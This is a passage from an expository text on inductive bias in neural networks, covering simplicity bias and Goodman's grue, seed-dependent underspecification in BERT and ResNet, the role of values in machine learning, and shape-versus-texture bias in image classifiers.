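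A strong simplicity bias also has drawbacks. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, changes its output whenever any single input changes. The trained network sometimes does worse than chance on unseen rows of this function. Mingard and colleagues also mention work arguing that networks are too biased toward simplicity and miss subtler patterns. A simple feature that predicts the training labels can also mislead an image classifier. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than it is at a standard deviation of 1, so their experiments only test the effect of weakening it.

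### Compressible data

Simplicity bias helps only if the functions people want networks to learn are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they are, and that the no-free-lunch theorems are therefore not a practical concern. Those theorems weight all labellings equally, which amounts to assuming that the data are incompressible. A random binary string has at most a one in 524,288 chance of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on a large set of randomly labelled examples, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the examples themselves.

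Real labels, unlike random ones, can usually be compressed. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, so a code can use short codewords for probable labels and long ones for improbable labels. Someone who has the inputs, the codewords and a compressed copy of the network can recover every label exactly. Goldblum and colleagues added the size of the codewords to the size of the compressed network for two collections of photographs and a range of data tables. In most cases the total was far smaller than a plain list of the labels, so those labels are almost certainly not random.

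They also tested whether networks show this preference for compressible data on tasks they were not designed for. A convolutional network looks for local patterns that can occur anywhere in an image. The researchers trained such networks on tables of data about, for example, clicks on advertisements and airline delays, turning each row into an image in which each pixel represented one column. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated. The networks still predicted well, and a guarantee based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. This is good evidence that a network's bias includes something more general than a bias towards the patterns found in photographs.

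Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated by formulas. For example, the short formula (2 + i) × i, where i counts from zero, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that need longer formulas, and its largest version favoured the simple sequences more than its smallest did. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its vast training text, so the researchers also used an untrained version of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights, to generate strings of ten binary symbols. Strings that repeat a short pattern were exponentially more common than strings without one. The trained GPT-2 showed the same preference more strongly, so some of the preference comes from the architecture and training strengthens it.

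On this view, a designer does not have to exclude complicated functions by, for example, allowing only straight lines. Goldblum and colleagues fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on each coefficient that was larger for higher powers of x. With few examples, this method did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial, and with many it did about as well as an unpenalized high-degree one. A learner with such a penalty would stay close to the line through (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), but could still switch to the cubic if a fourth point required it.

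This seems right as a reply to the averaged theorem, but it is inadequate as a reply to Goodman, because a world of grue emeralds is also compressible. Describing a record of emeralds that are green until t and blue afterwards takes only a few more digits than describing a record of green ones, to state the date. Compressibility rules out the overwhelming majority of functions, which look like coin tosses, but leaves most of the rivals a philosopher would think of.

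### Simple in which language?

One of the functions that Mingard and colleagues tested can be read as Goodman's "bleen". It has five inputs, and its 32 outputs are the string 1001 repeated eight times, so it outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. Let the fourth input be 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one, and let the fifth be 0 for a stone observed before t and 1 for any other. The function then outputs 1 for bleen stones, which are either blue and observed before t or green and not observed before t. Reversing every output gives grue. Another of their test functions, 0011 repeated eight times, copies the fourth input, so on the same reading it is green.

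Lempel-Ziv complexity does not distinguish between these functions, since each string has four words and a score of 20. The network may well produce them at different rates, however. Mingard and colleagues describe the bleen string as a simple function that the network has difficulty producing, and it never appeared in 100 million random draws. Its absence is weak evidence on its own, since 100 million uniform draws from the 2³² functions would also miss it about 98 times in 100. But there is an independent reason to expect a difference. A network can copy an input just by giving it enough weight, but it needs several units to compute whether two inputs are equal, because no single threshold unit can do it.

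Suppose the designer now replaces the colour sensor with a device that reports whether a stone is grue. Copying the fourth input then computes grue, and the network has to combine that input with the date to compute green:

| What the fourth input reports | Rule that copies one input | Rule that combines two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| green or blue | green | grue |
| grue or bleen | grue | green |

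The network has the same bias in both rows but favours a different colour word in each. The wiring of a network's inputs makes one of the two words basic, whereas nothing does so for Goodman's speakers. The architecture and the input encoding together act as the learner's language.

Changing the order of the inputs does not change a function's probability under a standard fully connected network with random weights. The network has a weight from every input to every unit in its first layer and draws all of these weights from the same distribution, so exchanging two inputs only exchanges two equally likely sets of weights. A function of seven inputs therefore has the same probability under all 5,040 orderings. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity, however, can change with the order. With five inputs, "the last two inputs are equal" scores 20 and "the second and fourth inputs are equal" scores 35, though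 a random network is equally likely to compute either. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the order of the rows and consider the effect negligible for simple orders. That may be true of the broad trend, but individual scores evidently do not measure how simple a function is for the network.

Randomly shuffling the outputs among the 128 rows of the truth table almost always turns the function that copies the first input into a patternless string, which random weights will practically never compute. But the shuffle can also go in front of the network, so that each input arrives as the digits of some other row. The shuffle and the network together form a learner with an equally strong bias, which now favours functions that look patternless to us. In a world whose regularities were shuffled in the same way, this learner would generalize as well as the ordinary network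 does in ours.

Mingard and colleagues answer that a complicated ordering needs a long description of its own, which should count toward the complexity. Specifying an arbitrary order of 128 rows takes about 716 binary digits, while writing out the function takes only 128. However, this method adds the length of an ordering's description only for the shuffled learner, because its order departs from numerical order. Someone who started from the shuffled order would need the same 716 digits to describe numerical order, just as speakers of "grue" need a date to define "green".

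A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits this relativity. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of a string's shortest programs differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. The constant becomes unimportant with enough data, but it may be larger than a string of 128 digits, so Harman's trick with new notation still works there, as Mingard and colleagues in effect concede. Networks also depart from program length for reasons unrelated to the constant. For example, they do not favour parity, although it has a very short program. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems whose solutions are recursive.

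### Fixing the language from outside

Complexity can favour green over grue only if the language is fixed first, and Scorzato proposes to fix it by measurement. In his example, a whole theory is packed into the equation Ξ = 0, which works only if a scientist can treat Ξ as a quantity like any other. But a real measurement gives a central value and a margin of error that covers an unbroken range around it, and nothing guarantees that Ξ has such a margin. He therefore requires every theory to list the quantities it takes to be directly measurable. Two formulations are equivalent only if they predict the same measurements with the same precision, and a theory's complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation. Scorzato counts grue among the problematic quantities. This makes sense near t, where a small error in the clock changes a reading from green to blue without passing through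 the colours in between.

The proposal is less decisive far from the time t. A colour meter with a built-in clock could print "grue" as steadily as an ordinary meter prints "green", and Scorzato accepts that the obstacle here is practical, not physical law. The proposal then depends mostly on which quantities are listed as directly measurable, and choosing that list is close to choosing the basic predicates.

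Aaronson's warning about concepts that go against the grain of the world fits the shuffled truth table, where every rule about colours or dates becomes a long list of exceptions. It fits grue less well, because grue adds only one comparison with a date, which takes a computer almost no time, and its predictions are wrong only after t.

### Explaining the match

Networks with ordinary encodings generalize well on ordinary data, so their language fits the world to some degree. It is less clear whether anyone has explained why. Mingard and colleagues infer from the success of networks across the sciences that the networks' biases must reflect something deep about the structure of nature, and they cite an argument that the laws of physics pick out mathematically simple functions. If that argument is right, it would explain why the world has short descriptions in the language of physics, but not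 why it also has short descriptions in the language of a neural network that reads pixels.

Selection probably explains part of the match between networks and data. Researchers kept the architectures that worked on their data, and they recorded that data in terms people had already found informative, not in a random code. The test with tables turned into images weakens the point about architectures, because nobody designed convolutional networks to predict airline delays. It doesn't weaken the point about data, because each pixel still held a value from a column that someone had thought worth recording. So far the experiments have measured how well networks match data as people encode it. The explanation therefore relies on earlier human judgments about which predicates to use, which Goodman wanted explained.

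A language also does not single out one function, because a simplicity bias spreads probability over many functions. Mingard and colleagues trained the same network on half of a truth table from 1,000 random starting points, and it learned many different functions, all of which fitted the training rows perfectly.

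## Identical training runs with different random seeds

The seven-input network of Mingard and colleagues learned different functions from different starting points, and so do networks in practical use. A number called the random seed determines the sequence of random numbers that training software uses, and therefore the network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually score about the same on a held-out test, but experiments from 2019 and 2020 showed that they can learn different rules.

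### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, 100 times. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. The task here was to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run used the same collection of sentence pairs, known as MNLI, and started from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

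All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out MNLI pairs. They also tended to give the same answers. Of the 9,815 pairs, there were 6,526 that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong. On average, two models agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels.

The researchers then gave the models a second test, HANS, which contains pairs that a crude rule gets wrong. In MNLI, two sentences that share most of their words tend to be a case of entailment, so a model can gain accuracy by assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. A model that always follows this rule scores zero on the misleading pairs in HANS, where tossing a coin would score 50 per cent. The 100 models varied widely:

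| First sentence | Sentence it does not entail | Lowest score (%) | Mean (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 45 | 72 |
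| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Across all five kinds together, the worst model scored 5 per cent and the best 55, so even the best had not learned English syntax. Every model scored at least 93 per cent on pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the right answer. The better models were therefore doing more than guessing, since they could to some extent distinguish these pairs from the ones where the rule fails.

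MNLI does contain misleading pairs. All 100 models failed on one in which the second sentence swaps the names of two horses. MNLI therefore differs from the gem laboratory, where emeralds never appear on black trays, because it includes cases that distinguish the two rules. But there are apparently so few that they hardly affect the score. Anyone can write more, and McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies, adding neglected constructions to the training set and using a stronger inductive bias.

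They attribute this to the loss having many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, with nothing to make training end at one rather than another. Later work supports part of this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 models by basin, a region of weight settings that one can cross without the loss rising much. This gave almost the same two groups as sorting the models by their scores on the misleading pairs. The worse models therefore seem to use a different strategy from the better ones, rather than a noisier version of the same strategy.

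### Predictors with nearly equal risk

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general condition its name. They define it through a predictor's risk, which is its expected loss on examples from the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on the training distribution, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y is its label and ℓ is the loss. A held-out test estimates the risk. Let F* be the set of predictors that a training procedure could return and whose risk is close to the lowest attainable. The procedure is underspecified if F* has many members. This is harmless if they all behave alike in use. If they behave differently on inputs from other distributions, the procedure may return a bad one even though F* contains a good one, because it selects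 by risk and their risks are nearly equal. Learning guarantees for a chosen function class don't prevent this, because they also concern only risk.

Other researchers call a set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. These models can differ in how fairly they treat groups of people or how easily a person can interpret them.

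D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with an epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But the first pair of values implies that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5 per cent. When the researchers fitted the model to simulated early counts, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search started. Later case counts would distinguish the two pairs, but epidemiologists can also estimate D separately by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

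A predictor can also fail in use because relying on the wrong feature improves its performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. One classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The doctor may have known something that the photograph does not show, so the predictor with the lowest risk has to use the ink, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse on the held-out test. More photographs of the same sort would only confirm that ink predicts cancer. In an underspecified failure, by contrast, a sound predictor does as well as any other on the training distribution, but the training procedure has no way to single it out.

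The gem laboratory could produce either failure. If every photograph shows the stone clearly, the colour rule and the tray rule both label every training photograph correctly, and a program that learns the tray rule fails because of underspecification. If some photographs are too blurred to show the colour of a small stone but still show the tray, the tray rule has the lower risk and the failure is structural. Both failures involve a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in training but not in the cases the designer cares about.

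Training the same network several times helps to show why it learned the wrong rule. If the best predictor has to use the wrong feature, every run should show the same defect. If the network chooses arbitrarily among equally good rules, the defects should vary. Variation is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but runs that all fail in the same way may just share a bias toward the wrong rule. For example, every copy of BERT failed on passive sentences, even though a model that understood passives would probably not have scored lower on MNLI.

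### Stress tests

Held-out tests can't distinguish the members of F*, so D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour. Some stress tests compare accuracy across groups within the ordinary data, such as patients with different skin types. Others use a new distribution, such as photographs with artificial snow, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. The researchers trained each system repeatedly, confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and then compared the stress-test scores.

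Their image study used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on some 300 million other images. These copies shared their pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the researchers initialized the remaining weights. For the stress tests, they used the ImageNet test photographs at the strongest level of distortion and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

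| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about twenty times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to how well it would handle distorted ones. The differences on ObjectNet were larger than one would expect if errors fell on the copies at random, though they look small. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16 per cent of the ordinary ones.

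The table also shows that the seed explains little of the accuracy lost to pixelation. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, while the spread among the 50 copies was only 2.4 points, so a lucky seed would not have prevented most of the loss. The larger network did much better on every stress test, but its copies were not consistently more alike than those of ResNet-50. They varied less on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast.

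In their language study, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times, which gave 100 predictors for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The researchers took each predictor's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and subtracted its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A predictor that does not associate the profession with either sex should give a difference of about zero. The researchers then compared the difference for each profession with the percentage of US workers in that profession who are women.

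On the held-out test, the predictors' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation between their gender differences and the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate predictors were hardly more likely to rely on gender (the rank correlations were 0.21 and 0.08), so predictors did not need the stereotype to perform well. Predictors from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, most clearly in the pronoun task, which suggests that pretraining had partly determined how much they relied on gender.

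A smaller experiment in medicine shows how this could affect patients. The researchers trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using three designs and five seeds for each. All 15 scored similarly on held-out data. Hospitals do many blood tests at routine hours and order extra ones for patients who worry the staff, so the time of a test carries information about the hospital's procedures as well as the patient's kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in the seed each reversed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in the patients' records. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test.

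### Measurements on newer models

Experiments like these cost far more on current language models, which are larger than BERT and ResNet-50. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers rarely compare several seeds when they fine-tune large models, because doing so is expensive. The paper's own test of whether seeds affect the cognitive biases of such models used three seeds.

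*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares a much larger set of runs, with 266 pretraining seeds, presumably on models small enough to pretrain hundreds of times. To rule out that some models had simply learned more than others, the researchers fine-tuned each one from the point where its held-out loss reached 0.960 ± 0.005. The models still differed in how well they generalized.

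A seed's success seems to depend on the combination of its initial weights and data order. The researchers took ten seeds and pretrained one model for every pairing of initial weights and data order, 100 in all. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). With only one pretraining run per pairing, the evidence is not conclusive. If it holds up, nobody can pick good initial weights in advance and reuse them on other data.

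Even ordinary test scores can depend on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for five fine-tuning seeds on standard language tasks. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.2). The comparison found no evidence that any seed was better across tasks, although some practitioners believe that 42 is lucky.

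Some of the difference in test scores between seeds is noise, because a finite set of questions will happen to suit some runs better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates this noise from 1,000 fine-tunings each of two versions of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution, so most of the apparent differences between runs were noise. The larger version's standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of its differences were real. Five seeds are too few to separate noise from real differences in this way. There is even less evidence for the largest language models, and a developer who trains one only once has no direct way to see how runs with other seeds would have behaved.

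### What chance adds to the riddle

In his riddle, Goodman asked what justifies projecting "green", but he could take for granted that people who share a language and a history of projections all project it. The hundred copies of BERT shared their pretrained weights, their training data and every setting the designers chose, yet they gave different answers about whether a lawyer had visited a doctor. McCoy and colleagues contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences but grow up with much the same grammar.

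In this setting, inductive bias makes some functions more likely to be learned than others, and the seed determines which one a particular run learns. When one function is overwhelmingly likely, as with passive sentences, the seed makes almost no difference. When two strategies are both fairly likely, one model may follow word order and another ignore it because the computer drew different random numbers. The random draw explains why the models differ, but it gives no reason to trust what either one learned.

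Fixing the seed makes the outcome repeatable, but no better supported by the data. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, the same procedure with two different seeds counts as two learners, and neither is better over all possible targets. Averaging the predictions of many runs is a common way to improve held-out accuracy, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that it may not help on stress tests, because the average includes bad predictors as well as good ones.

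The designer can instead train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This uses evidence that the held-out test doesn't provide, and it need not reduce accuracy. But it works only for behaviours that somebody thought to test. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language-inference models, success on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another, so a model chosen because it handles word overlap well might still be poor at negation or arithmetic.

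### Whether the choice of rule involves values

Several philosophers have concluded from underdetermination that machine-learning algorithms inevitably embody social or ethical values. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson starts, like Goodman, from the point that every inductive procedure needs assumptions besides its data, which she calls "canons of inference". Defenders of the "value-free ideal" accept the need for such assumptions but would admit only canons that promote truth, such as the accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness on Thomas Kuhn's list. Johnson denies that anyone can separate these from social values.

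Johnson bases this on work by the philosopher Helen Longino. Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with accepted ones. A feminist scientist might instead favour novel theories, on the grounds that the accepted ones helped sustain the oppression of women. Johnson argues that the justification for adopting either standard will be partly social.

Johnson also argues that a standard can take on the values of the society that uses it. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Treating the male body as the default was simpler, and researchers took two decades to show that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. If she is right, an engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one, or decides how heavily to penalize each kind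 of error, may be making a social judgment without realizing it.

In *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint from December 2025, Sterkenburg accepts that values enter the design of learning algorithms but argues that underdetermination alone does not show it. He finds that many of designers' reasons for their choices concern truth. For example, when Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they based its design on the belief that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others. Hume's argument may show that such beliefs have no ultimate justification, but it doesn't follow that social values can provide one. Sterkenburg points out that if they could, they would solve the problem of induction.

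Sterkenburg makes a similar reply to the philosopher Ravit Dotan, who used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue for the role of values. He says a designer can supply the necessary bias by choosing assumptions that seem likely to be true of the problem at hand, but he concedes that such beliefs never settle every detail. For example, LeCun's group measured error by squared differences partly because their training algorithm could not use a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg leaves open whether to class this kind of convenience with ethical and social values. He also admits that designing an algorithm is hard to separate from deciding what it is for, which is where social considerations most obviously come in.

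Seeds are an awkward case for both Sterkenburg and Johnson. A designer has no scientific or ethical reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18, so picking one expresses no values. Yet the seed partly determined how strongly D'Amour and colleagues' predictors associated professions with gender. Values become relevant when the designer must choose among several models that are equally accurate on held-out data. Choosing the copy of BERT that best identifies who visited whom needs no ethical argument, since it gets more sentences right. Choosing the model that relies least on gender might be justified in a similar way if the purpose is to find what a pronoun refers to. But a model that is better on one stress test may be worse on another, and then the designer has to decide which errors matter more. Sterkenburg's point still holds, because both scientific and ethical reasons can guide the choice when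 held-out accuracy doesn't settle it, but Johnson's conclusion is hard to avoid in practice.

A designer who trains only one model also faces the decision. Johnson argues separately, from what philosophers call inductive risk, that anyone who accepts a fallible conclusion must judge how bad it would be to be wrong. A self-driving car, for example, needs a lower error rate than a program that switches on office lights. Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally consider this the strongest argument for the role of values, and he does not dispute it. The argument is especially strong for an untested seed, because the held-out score doesn't measure how often the model will be wrong outside the training distribution.

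## Shape, texture and background in image classifiers

The same network can learn different rules when trained with different random seeds, but some biases appear in almost every network of a given kind. Image classifiers are a well-studied example. A photograph of a cow shows an outline, a hide, some colours and usually a field, and any of these may predict the label "cow" in the training photographs.

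### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In their account, only some of all possible rules fit the training set, and only some of those also pass a held-out test from the same distribution. These include the intended solution, which also works on other distributions, and shortcuts, which don't.

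Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images that each contain one star or one moon. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore pass the held-out test by using the object's shape, its location or the number of white pixels. A fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance on images that broke the link between location and object. A convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it from relying on location in this way. Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations about it.

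In ordinary photographs, shortcuts often come from real relationships. Cows graze on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass but then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs helps little if most of the new cows are also standing on grass. Similarly, a network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans. It predicted pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

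### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. The two cues agree in an ordinary photograph, so the researchers created 1,200 images in which they conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the study had classified the original pictures correctly. Ten people saw each altered image for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

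When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks chose it much less often, with AlexNet at 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet at 31.2, ResNet-50 at 22.1 and VGG-16 at 17.2. These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. Another ten people, asked to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still tended to choose the shape.

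A texture rule works well on ImageNet itself. A modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 did so for 92.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that a CNN may not learn much else if textures are sufficient.

To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the small-patch network's score fell to 10.0 per cent. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on ordinary photographs. It also scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, whereas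 the network trained on those scored only 16.4 per cent on repainted ones. The same architecture can therefore learn either rule, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed the preference for texture to ImageNet, not to the design of the networks.

### Changing the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, began by testing whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so that the two cues differed only in scale. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

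The researchers then looked for the source of the preference in how people train networks on ImageNet. Most training procedures use data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. A standard alteration cuts out a random piece of the photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of it, and enlarges it. This often removes the outline of the object but leaves its texture. When the researchers always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's rate of choosing shape rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Other alterations make texture less reliable, and their effects add up. Each row of this table includes all the changes above it:

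| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape chosen in conflicts (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Added noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Pieces of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

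The last network usually follows the shape, but its accuracy on ImageNet is 5.5 points lower. Texture apparently helps predict ImageNet's labels, which include many breeds of dog with similar outlines.

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 first trained to detect how far a photograph had been rotated chose shape in 32.3 per cent of conflicts, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on ordinary labels. An objective that rewards a network for representing two altered versions of a photograph similarly raised the rate to 37.0 per cent. But training on ordinary labels with the same alterations gave 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably explain most of that gain. Architecture also had a modest effect. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, left the rate almost unchanged, and three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged from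 14.9 to 36.7 per cent.

The categories a network has to distinguish also affect which cue it uses. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained small networks to distinguish pigs either from cats, dogs and lions or from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. Hair sets a pig apart only from the second group. When the researchers smoothed away the pigs' texture, the networks trained with the second group lost more accuracy on pigs. The experiment was small, with four categories per task, but it shows why asking which cue a network uses for "pig" can be misleading if the question doesn't name the alternatives.

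### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and procedure of the cue-conflict test:

- Style transfer copies colours and small pieces of outline along with the texture, so an answer that matches the "texture" may depend on something else.
- It covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more of the image than the shape.
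- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

A control experiment in the original study gives the second objection some support. Geirhos and colleagues filled the outline of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still classified mostly by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than in the main test.

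Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, and measured how much of their original accuracy they kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Using a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The participants chose from a list of words instead of icons.

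| Accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but almost three quarters when shuffling broke up local shape. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

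The two tests can give opposite results for the same network without either being wrong. A network might recognize both shape and texture perfectly but follow texture whenever the two conflict. The cue-conflict test would show that it always prefers texture, yet weakening the texture would not reduce its accuracy, because it could still classify the image by shape. The first test measures which cue the network follows when cues conflict, and the second measures how much its accuracy depends on a cue when the others remain. The first kind of test is needed to predict how a network will classify a cow on a beach, and the second to predict how it will handle images from a blurred camera.

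The comparison between cues in the second test is also uneven. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the larger loss under shuffling may therefore come from the stronger disruption. Shuffling also creates straight edges that ordinary photographs don't contain. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters only reduce a cue and may add artefacts, and that some modern training methods use alterations similar to shuffling. Comparing people with networks within a single column is safer because both saw the same images.

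Part of the original claim still holds. People and standard convolutional networks resolved the conflicts very differently, and even in the new test, ResNet-50 with basic training lost about ten times as much accuracy as people when the texture was weaker. But these networks do not seem to rely on texture alone, because shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact and a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture also fails, though the 2018 study had already shown that retraining could reverse the preference.

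The newer experiments also support the idea that the data influence which cue a network uses. Burgert and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on different kinds of images. Those trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Compared with these, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Relying on texture may be appropriate for a class such as farmland, which has a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline.

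### Water birds on land

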